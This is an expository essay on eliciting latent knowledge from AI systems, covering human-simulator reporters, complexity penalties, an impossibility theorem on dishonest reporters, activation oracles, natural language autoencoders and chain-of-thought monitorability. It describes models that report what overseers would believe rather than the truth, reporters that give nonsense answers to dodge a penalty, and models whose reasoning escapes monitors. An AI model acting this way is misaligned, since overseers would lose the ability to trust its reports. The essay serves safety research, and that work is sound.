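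A penalty on complexity looks promising in the vault example, because the function f took three lines, whereas a human simulator has to contain the overseer's whole picture of robbers, cameras and locks, and of how they affect one another. But the translator's size also depends on the predictor, and it grows as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Suppose the predictor stopped tracking objects and tracked molecules, then atoms, then the fields of fundamental physics. At the level of atoms, f would have to specify which arrangements of carbon count as a diamond, which enormous collections of molecules count as a bag, and when one is inside the other. The human simulator depends only on the human net and reads only the videos and the actions, so it stays the same size and eventually becomes the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't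 realistic and couldn't continue forever, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect.

A more exact version uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People in that world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally. The translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator stores how people expect each object to behave, so its size grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the translator is therefore the more complex reporter, even in a world with such simple rules.

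The translator also has an advantage in computation time. In the vault it needs to check at most 1,000 cells, while the human simulator must run through a person's reasoning about the whole situation to answer even one question. This advantage too can disappear as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues mention a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. At one step per variable and a billion steps a second, checking them all would take nearly three hours. If imitating a person's reasoning takes a fixed amount of computation, it eventually becomes faster than translating.

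The counterexample is weaker here, though. Exact reasoning in the human net must sometimes take a lot of time, because the world contains problems such as working out the contents of an encrypted message. A human simulator that tries harder on difficult problems uses more time, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The encrypted message wouldn't help the trainer favor the translator, since probably neither reporter could work out its contents. The trainer would need problems that are hard to solve by human reasoning, that the predictor has solved anyway, and for which translating is the fastest way to the right answer. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone could build such a dataset, and they thought this penalty more promising than the strategies they had considered before it.

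One variant penalizes the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it reads. If the predictor works forward in time, the translator can stop reading when it reaches the theft, whereas the human simulator needs the rest of the video. The counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera and later steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers from whichever fact it can establish first will therefore read less than the translator and report that the diamond is safe.

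Another idea is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translating reporter that looks for the diamond in particular variables of one predictor will produce gibberish when attached to another, while a human simulator works with any predictor whose videos it can read. However, a human simulator could escape the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if it isn't the expected one. This check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe.

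Requiring the answers to depend on the predictor's internal state as well as the video would not be enough either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses entries to a competition on the problem, describes a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed, a number used to generate a random choice. The reporter picks one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video and answers as if it were real. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but convey nothing the predictor knows. When the human simulator needs much less computation than translation, this reporter also needs less.

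None of this proves that no penalty can work. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They describe the training environment by a causal influence diagram, a graph of cause and effect that includes the AI's decisions and the reward it gets for them. A question names a variable Y, and an answer states a value for it. An honest answer y is the value that the AI's own model of the world, M, makes most probable given what it has observed:

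P_M(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_M(Y = y′ | observations), for every other value y′

An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee trusts an assistant's mistaken signal. But Friedl and colleagues show that honest and true answers coincide when an AI has enough information to settle the question and is capable enough to use it. In such cases, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

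The trouble comes from the person or mechanism that judges the answers, which Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. In their example, an engineer marks pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to predict the marks. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to anticipate, every AI that does as well as possible in training is dishonest, because it gives the engineer's wrong answer instead of its own. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the AI cannot predict them.

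The main theorem covers the case where the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code with faults too subtle for her to see. In training, a rule that rewards the true answer and a rule that rewards the engineer's answer always reward the same answers. An AI that always gives the answer the engineer would give therefore gets the highest possible reward under both rules, but on the subtle faults it will report what she would believe. A training method that might produce any AI with the highest reward might produce this one, so it can't guarantee an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct.

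The theorem relies heavily on the condition that the method is indifferent between all the AIs that do equally well in training, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that condition. It shows exactly why correct labels do not remove the evaluator's imitator from the candidates, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce the imitator. Training may tend to favour honest reporters in some way nobody has identified, and a trainer may be able to add such a tendency, which was the purpose of the penalties. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using methods that examine a model's internals as a source of feedback.

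They also assume that the AI and the people training it have the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one variable. These assumptions exclude ontology mismatch. The imitator is therefore a danger even when there is nothing to translate, and a mismatch would add another difficulty. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model of the world.

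*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get round the evaluator's limits by training a language model to respond to evaluators of different quality and telling it which kind it faces. In use, people ask the model for the response that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, hoping it has some knowledge of what that would be. Since people can't provide labels from an ideal evaluator, the model's behaviour in that setting again depends on how it generalises. It might report the truth, or what a very careful person would conclude from the video.

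### Making the answers true

Even a reporter that translates the predictor's variables might give them the wrong meanings. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Training a reporter on people's answers can be seen as a search for an interpretation of the predictor's network under which those answers are true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. So if the labellers' answers do not contradict one another, some assignment of meanings makes them all "true", but those meanings may have nothing to do with diamonds.

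Twenty yes-or-no labels can form 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. If a network had ten million internal features that switched on and off at random, about ten of them would match all twenty labels by coincidence, and a reporter could treat any of them as meaning "the diamond is in the vault". Forty labels would almost certainly eliminate these, since they can form about a trillion patterns. But a reporter can also combine features in a huge number of ways, and more labels eliminate only the interpretations that conflict with them.

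An interpretation that follows the labellers' beliefs never disagrees with them. Suppose the reporter takes "the diamond" to mean whatever the camera shows as a diamond. In the ordinary case, the phrase refers to the stone in cell 445. In the tampering case, it refers to the picture on the screen in cell 31. That screen is in the vault, so the reporter answers "in the vault". The answer is true under the reporter's interpretation, even though the overseer has lost her diamond.

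Davidson's interpreter assumed that a speaker was mostly right, but could revise a translation if the speaker's behaviour counted against it. A trainer who uses only people's answers assumes that the predictor agrees with her in every labelled case, and nothing the predictor does can count against that assumption. The completeness theorem shows that agreement with the labels is poor evidence of a correct dictionary. It does not show that training will find a bad interpretation, or guarantee that a bad one will be short, use only the parts of a given network, or fit the next label. Better evidence of a correct dictionary would have to come from the structure of the network, for instance from a check that the variables a reporter reads as "diamond" are the ones the predictor uses to work out how a diamond would behave.

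### Whether familiar questions are enough

Even a reliable translator would answer only the questions people can ask. Christiano and colleagues aim for what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already make sense to people and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. They think there is a good chance that such answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

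In their argument, people are much like the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. An overseer then needs to know whether people are alive and well, and whether the camera shows them as they really are. In a world that is going well, these questions have clear answers, so if it becomes unclear whether someone is alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

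A narrow question can have a clear answer even when an AI's ontology is very different from a human's. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI may have no variable for a lasting object. But it should answer "yes" if nobody has touched the chair, since in her terms the chair looks the same as it did then because it is the same chair. If somebody has replaced it with a copy, that explanation is wrong, however the AI represents furniture. The overseer needs the reporter to explain why things look normal.

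Another of their examples resembles phlogiston with the roles reversed. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. When ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that the overseers attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, the reporter should say that it was not miasma. They would not count a mistake here against a method, however, because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle many cases. Like the modern renderings of phlogiston, this translation works for individual sentences but does not convey the reasoning behind them. Overseers who hear that miasma was present might air the rooms but leave the sick among the healthy.

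A translating reporter might fail even on clear questions. *Is ELK enough?* considers plans that make the overseer see a simulated diamond in place of the real one. To predict what she will see, a predictor might keep only one diamond variable and use it for the simulated diamond. The reporter would then answer "yes" for all such plans, whatever happened to the real diamond. The essay claims only that such a predictor is possible, accurate and somewhat more efficient than one that tracks both diamonds, not that it is likely. ELK is meant to elicit what a model knows, but this predictor may no longer keep track of the real diamond.

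Narrow elicitation deliberately leaves out facts for which people have no variable. Christiano and colleagues imagine Alice asking Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10. Bob says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have altered the electrical field in a neuron. They would accept "chance" as the reporter's explanation, because people have no more detailed account of such choices that the machines would contradict. They accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about. They recognise that someone could use such events to change what people value, and they hope to prevent this by other means.

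The loss can affect things that people already care about. Suppose it is 1763, a century before chemists discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and the vault contains a piece of jadeite. A plan would turn it into nephrite. When the overseer asks whether the jade is still there, a perfect translator answers "yes", which is true in her language. If only jadeite will serve her purpose, she has lost what she wanted to protect. She could ask whether the stone will change in any way, but the answer would be "yes" for almost every plan, since any stone warms slightly or loses a few atoms. To ask about the change that matters, she needs the distinction between the two minerals.

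A more ambitious reporter could warn her when the answer depends on a distinction she does not have. It would report that the jade is still there but her vocabulary leaves out something relevant. She would then know that she was missing something, but not what. She could reject every plan that came with such a warning, but if the predictor has knowledge that people lack, many of its best plans may come with one. If she did not reject those plans, she would have to learn the distinction or approve plans she could not judge.

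## Present-day tools that put a model's internal states into English

Researchers have begun to build reporters for real language models. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, which later layers use. Activations are the nearest thing a language model has to the predictor's variables in the vault, but nobody has labelled them. Several tools now take activations as input and produce English text.

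### Questions about an activation

*LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, treated the task as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the steps. Researchers start with a prompt that gives the model under study (the target) a known attribute, for example by telling it to talk like a pirate. They record the target's activations and pair them with a question and correct answer about the attribute. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. The researchers then train a decoder, also a language model, to answer the questions from the activations.

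Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied material and gave them harder tests. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its input is a question in English, the number of a layer, and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. If v is an activation from the target and h is the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, the oracle continues its computation from

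h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment. The training set had about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked the oracle to guess up to 20 tokens that came before or after those whose activations it received.

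Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on twenty target models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The text the targets were reading did not contain the word either. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. When the secret was an encoded instruction that the target was following, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks. An investigator could use an answer that is right one time in five as a lead, but an overseer could not rely on it to approve a plan. The oracles also do not indicate when they are guessing, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

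An oracle may score well by working out from the activations what text the target has read and then answering from that text, as any reader could. This is called text inversion, and it resembles what the human simulator does with the video. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained targets on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave a target only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food. For the openly available models, accuracy on such questions was about 5% without oracle training and about 14% with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracles were therefore reading something besides the text. But the targets got more than 80% of open-ended questions right when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the targets could have said. Part of the shortfall may be due to the targets, which did little better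 than chance on yes-or-no questions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as one of the problems that make oracles hard to evaluate, and it also finds faults in the LatentQA conversations and the token-guessing task. Its partial remedies include feeding the oracle activations from several layers and training it on text the target wrote. The evidence for the original decoder is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained a decoder on the LatentQA data alone, and it did about as well on the secrets as the best earlier methods that look inside the model. However, *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) gives no score for LatentQA because the released code and model did not reproduce it.

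All these decoders, like the reporters in the vault example, are trained on questions whose answers people already know. The results with the secret words suggest that the decoders generalise somewhat beyond those questions, but nobody can write training answers about a concept that people lack.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder needs no answers from people. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, takes a single activation h and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, uses only the description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Anthropic, where the team works, explains the design by saying that nobody knows what an activation encodes,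 so people can't check a description directly, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 1 between activations and h̄, and 0.3 between activations and their reconstructions, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

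This objective doesn't require readable English. The verbaliser writes readable English because an earlier stage of training taught it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. To produce these summaries, the researchers asked Claude to read part of a text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking" about at the point where the text stopped. The descriptions therefore start as guesses, in human terms, about the target's processing, and later training only makes them more useful for reconstruction.

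In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and was about to complete the couplet. The description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

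Descriptions can also include something nobody had thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language well before the reply began, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. To learn this from an oracle, someone would have had to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian, and the question would have suggested an answer.

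The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser referred to a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false statements were still related to the passage's subject, and statements about the general theme were correct more often than statements about details. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false statements hardly changed.

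### What a model is ready to say

These decoders all assume that English can express what is in an activation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which parts of an activation the model itself can put into words. On their definition, a representation is verbalizable if strengthening it makes the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later, on average over many texts. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) for the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. For each layer, they used 1,000 texts to compute

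J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the last layer, where the model chooses its words. Averaging removes effects specific to one sentence and leaves the model's general tendency to say a particular thing. Combining J(ℓ) with the model's output step gives one direction in activation space for each token in the vocabulary. Usually only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and the J-space is the set of activations that combinations this small can produce.

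Gurnee and colleagues tested the definition by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, that item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

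The same directions affect reasoning that the model does not write down. When Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

Other processing does not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have been using some other representation of the language, which the swap had not changed.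 Similarly, no numbers appeared in the J-space when the model only had to break lines at the right width, but they did appear when someone asked how long a line was.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside it mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping, so the other 90% should not be read as thoughts the model can't express. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, although its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Some of what lies outside the J-space could still matter to an overseer. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and they allow that a misaligned behaviour might bypass it if the model had practised that behaviour enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues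 raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour can't put the trigger into words, even where direct analysis of its internals could find it.

The method is also badly suited to machine-only concepts. It has one direction for each token, so a concept that takes a phrase to express, or has no name at all, gets no direction. It might appear as a cluster of related words instead. After reading just the word "shark" in a list, the model also had "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" active. If a machine-only concept appeared as a list like that, a reader would naturally look for a familiar idea that the words had in common. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to longer expressions, but still in ordinary language.

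### Reasoning that the model writes out

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and an overseer can read these without a decoder. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-space harmed a model's performance on math problems much less when the model wrote out its steps. They think the written text then held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. If so, written reasoning is sometimes part of the computation, which makes it better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

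Words in a reasoning trace may not keep their usual meanings, however. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that reasoning traces used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in non-standard ways. An overseer who meets such a word is in the position Kuhn was in with Aristotle's "motion". She can collect the sentences that use it and work out what the model means by it, which is lexicon learning on a small scale. She might miss a smaller shift in meaning, because the sentences might not look odd.

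A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability, or how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, rates Astra significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. OpenAI says its findings about Astra escaping monitoring come largely from adversarial tests, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT‑5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

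A model can become harder to monitor without using strange vocabulary, because it may do more of its reasoning internally without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. Overseers would then depend more on decoders.

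### Checking whether the words fit

A description in English will sound like a human concept even if it matches the model's concept poorly. For the vault category that includes good fakes, a verbaliser might write "the diamond is on its pedestal". Because the reconstructor trains alongside the verbaliser, it can learn to turn that sentence back into exactly the right activation. The reconstruction score would then be perfect even though an overseer who relied on the description would mistake every fake in the category for the real diamond.

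A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining it, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues this at length. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result by Chalnev, who built a similar system independently. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the two halves of the system worked together, and did not think it showed that the descriptions were good. Linear probes, simple classifiers that work directly on the activation's numbers, sorted the same activations more accurately.

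A description can also score well while leaving out something important, because variance is a poor guide to importance. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, 6–7% of a concept's variance largely determined what the model reported. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so a description with that score could omit a part of that size.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several further checks. Each can expose some bad descriptions, but a consistent mistranslation could pass it.

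| Check | Result | How a bad fit could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one statement and rebuild the activation | Deleting true statements did more harm than deleting false ones, but only as a noisy average | A misleading phrase may still help the reconstructor |
| Paraphrase the description or translate it into French | The score fell only slightly | The new wording may carry the same unusual sense |
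| Compare descriptions at nearby tokens | Statements that recurred were more likely to be true | A systematic mistake recurs too |
| Change "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers | The target more often gave the odd number that the user had requested | The word may name something that only resembles a reward |

Paraphrasing is a weaker check than it looks, because it only tests whether two wordings are equivalent to the reconstructor. Research on invented words has found machine-only synonyms, which a model treats alike and people do not. The same research uses plug-in evaluation, which replaces the concept with a description and compares the model's behaviour before and after.

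Other checks test whether the words come from the activation at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* keeps the list of candidate phrases fixed and swaps in a different activation. If the ranking stays the same, it does not depend on what the model was representing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for facts such as the native language of an English essay's author. It also asks the target for the fact in 32 wordings, to check that the target does not readily state it.

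The best evidence of a bad fit comes from cases that the human concept and the model's category would classify differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one such case when they searched descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. Most of their evidence supported this reading, since the signs were more common in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to make them rarer. But the signs also appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. The grading system may have misclassified the descriptions, or the model's category may cover evaluation as a topic as well as the belief that one is under way, in which case "evaluation awareness" is a poor name for it. Examining more conversations about evaluations, held outside any test, would help decide between these explanations.

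Building cases like these requires guessing how the two concepts might differ, which is difficult when people lack the model's concept. An overseer could instead collect activations that receive the same description and check whether they fall into separate groups that lead the model to act differently. If they do, the English phrase may blur a distinction, as "jade" once did. The overseer would then have to compare cases from each group to learn what the distinction was.

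## Having people adopt the machine's model of the world

Human labels cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, but they could if overseers learned more. If overseers came to understand plans that fool them today, a simulator of their earlier beliefs would get those cases wrong, and training would penalize the errors. Christiano and colleagues considered two such proposals, both of which change the overseer's Bayes net.

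### Science with AI assistants

People constantly change their picture of the world by reading books, going to school and listening to arguments, and by working together to make observations, propose hypotheses and run experiments. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science", using the term more broadly than usual. A model in training may learn much faster than people do, so the researchers suggest using AI systems to automate the process and help human understanding keep pace.

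The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Researchers have several ideas for preventing this, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Loosely, in all of these, developers train an AI only on tasks that they can repeatedly break into smaller ones, until a person can check the smallest directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants honestly describe what they find, to see whether a problem remains even then.

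For example, an overseer with such assistants might learn enough new physics to corrupt the camera's memory herself. If she hid a theft this way and labelled the case correctly, a reporter that reasoned only with her old concepts would give an answer that did not match her label.

Christiano and colleagues object that this may take too much effort. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numbers to reduce its errors. A person doing science changes her beliefs for reasons she can follow. We have no particular reason to expect both procedures to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Some facts may be easier to learn through science, and others through gradient descent.

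Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape into which a protein folds. Developers could train a more powerful successor, or a model that explains, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model might well cost much more. Biologists might then find that training large networks was the best way to predict living systems, while knowing nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

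Christiano and colleagues want a competitive method, one that needs only a little more computation than training the same system without it. Suppose that the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train and that developers will use at most 110. If assistants would need 1,000 units to teach people everything the predictor knows, people will learn only part of it. Training can then produce a reporter that is still a human simulator, though it simulates a better-educated human who reasons as well as possible with the best concepts people could learn within that limit. This reporter matches every label but fails on any trick that relies on something people did not learn.

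The counterexample shows only that this could happen. Christiano and colleagues grant that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, and they don't estimate how much more expensive that would be. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* expected them to find debate and similar methods unreliable, and expresses surprise that their only counterexample concerned computation. It is hard to see why computation would matter in the vault story, since the owner of a valuable diamond could presumably pay more for a system she can trust. The paper guesses that they care about expense because it matters in the real world. Their own text supports this, since they fear that if opaque planning works very well, someone will deploy it despite the risks, so a much more expensive safe method might go unused. The counterexample is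 therefore weak if the overseer can pay more and wait longer, but much stronger if she has rivals who won't.

### Searching for better beliefs

If gradient descent is such a good way to acquire knowledge, people might apply a similar search to their own beliefs. Imitative generalization searches for the change to people's beliefs that most improves their predictions. Write z for a set of notes describing such a change. A person takes the notes as true and predicts the outcome of a case x. If the outcome was in fact y, then P(y | x, z) is the probability she gave it. Her prior for z is how probable she thought the notes before she saw how well they fitted the data. The search looks for the notes with the highest value of

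log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the recorded cases. The sum favours notes that help people predict, and the first term counts against notes that they find far-fetched.

Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist wants to predict whether a substance will become lighter or heavier when he heats it in air. According to note A, burning substances give off phlogiston and become lighter. According to note B, they take up part of the air and become heavier, unless the product escapes as a gas. He thinks note A has a 1 in 5 chance of being right and note B a 1 in 50 chance. He has records of four experiments. For each experiment and note, the table gives the probability he would assign to the actual result if he took the note as true, followed by the natural logarithm of that probability.

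| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 (−1.6) | 0.02 (−3.9) |
| Charcoal became lighter | 0.95 (−0.1) | 0.50 (−0.7) |
| Tin became heavier | 0.10 (−2.3) | 0.90 (−0.1) |
| Lead became heavier | 0.10 (−2.3) | 0.90 (−0.1) |
| Iron became heavier | 0.10 (−2.3) | 0.90 (−0.1) |
| Total score | −8.6 | −4.9 |

He adopts note B because it has the higher score. If he had tested only charcoal and tin, note A would have scored higher, at −4.0 against −4.7 for note B, because he initially found it more plausible. The result for lead puts note B ahead.

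The prior also keeps out accidental rules. A third note might state that bodies whose names begin with C become lighter and all others become heavier. It fits the four results perfectly, so its score loses nothing on the data. But if the chemist gives it one chance in a billion, its score starts at −20.7 and ends up the lowest. A neural network trained directly on records lacks the chemist's judgment of which rules are absurd, so it may learn one that is just as accidental, like the classifier that associated wolves with snow.

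Once the search has found the best notes, people use them to label a sample of the new cases they care about. A model then learns to imitate those labels on further cases of the same kind. Because people do the generalising from old cases to new ones, the model only has to imitate how they generalise, which explains the method's name.

### What the search might cost

No person could read every candidate set of notes and predict every case, so developers would have to train one model to imitate a person's predictions and another to imitate her judgements of plausibility. They would then use both models to run the search.

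This may itself be uncompetitive. A network trained directly on the records has to learn which outcome goes with which case. The imitator has to learn what a person would predict in each case after reading whatever notes the search proposes, which may be much harder. The task would be easier if the imitator only had to be accurate for notes close to the best ones found so far, and that might be enough. But developers also have to find the notes. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a long text is difficult to improve that way. If the whole procedure costs ten times as much as direct training, it has the same fault as AI-assisted science.

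Reading is also a poor substitute for practice. A person who has read a few pages about proteins will predict less well than someone who has spent years with the data, and a network trained on all of the data may do better than either. AI assistants could let the reader use notes far longer than she could read herself, perhaps a whole library. The notes could also include a neural network with English labels on its parts, which she could run without working through its details.

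Those labels could be wrong without making her predictions of the video any less accurate. For example, a part of the network that responds to the picture on the camera could be labelled "diamond". She would have to judge that the label was implausible from how that part connects to the others. The prior is supposed to include this judgement, but nobody knows how well people could make it for a large network.

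Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalization even more speculative than AI-assisted science. They set the technical difficulties aside and ask what would happen if it worked.

### A model with no diamond in it

They hoped that the search would leave familiar variables in place. For example, it might add what people need to know about transistors while "diamond" and "robber" kept their old meanings. The overseer could then answer the same questions as before, but more accurately. But the search scores notes on how well they predict the data, which here are videos. The best Bayes net may therefore discard the familiar variables altogether, which is the ontology-mismatch counterexample.

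Suppose the overseer adopts such a net. Its variables are w₁, w₂ and so on, and none of them stands for an object. With enough computing power she can work out

P(v₂ | v₁, a, z)

for any plan, and so forecast the video as well as the predictor does. Then someone asks her whether the diamond is safe. She can give the probability that w₃₀₇ will be greater than 2, and the probability that the camera will show a diamond, but she has no way to get from these to an answer.

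The prior works against this, since people would find a world without objects far-fetched, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose they think the best net with a diamond variable is a million times more probable than the best net without one. The net with the variable then starts 13.8 ahead on the natural log scale. If its predictions are worse by an average of 0.001 per case on that scale, it loses that lead after about 13,800 cases, and training sets are often much larger.

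A net could also keep a variable's name but change its meaning. "Diamond" might come to cover anything that sends the right pattern of light to the camera. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad as losing the variable, or worse if the person doesn't notice. Kuhn warned bilinguals about the same confusion, but here the search would introduce it even if no one spoke carelessly.

One possible fix is to add records of the diamond's status to the data, so that the notes must help people predict "safe" or "gone" in addition to the video. But people would make those records, so notes that led to a human simulator's answers would fit them just as well. The fix would also cover only the questions that someone had included in advance.

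Christiano and colleagues think nobody knows enough to say confidently how often the best model would lack familiar concepts. Besides the mismatch in physics, which they think is unlikely, they imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from principles about societies and the spread of ideas, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as the AI using higher-level or lower-level concepts than people do. They also find it plausible that models mostly use human concepts.

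Gurnee and colleagues' experiments somewhat support the more hopeful view, since their language model used a representation of "spider" to work out a number of legs. However, that model had learned from human text, and a predictor trained only on video would have no such guide to human concepts.

### Recognising the right correspondence

People may be able to understand such a net once they have it, even if they could not have discovered it by doing science. Christiano and colleagues compare this with aliens who are simulating our universe giving us its code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns its states into a video of us walking around. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules. But if people could watch the code run alongside the video, they might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday things.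 The right correspondence might be obvious once they had it, and their understanding might "click into place".

If people could recognise the right correspondence quickly, developers might be able to use that ability to train a reporter. Christiano and colleagues also wanted a description of how people would know that a correspondence was correct. It had to apply to any net they might receive, though the procedure could be too slow to run in practice. Without such a description, the overseer and her assistants have to work out where the diamond is from a net that predicts very well. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider themselves back at the original problem of training a reporter, where a search for one that fits the labels may again find a human simulator.

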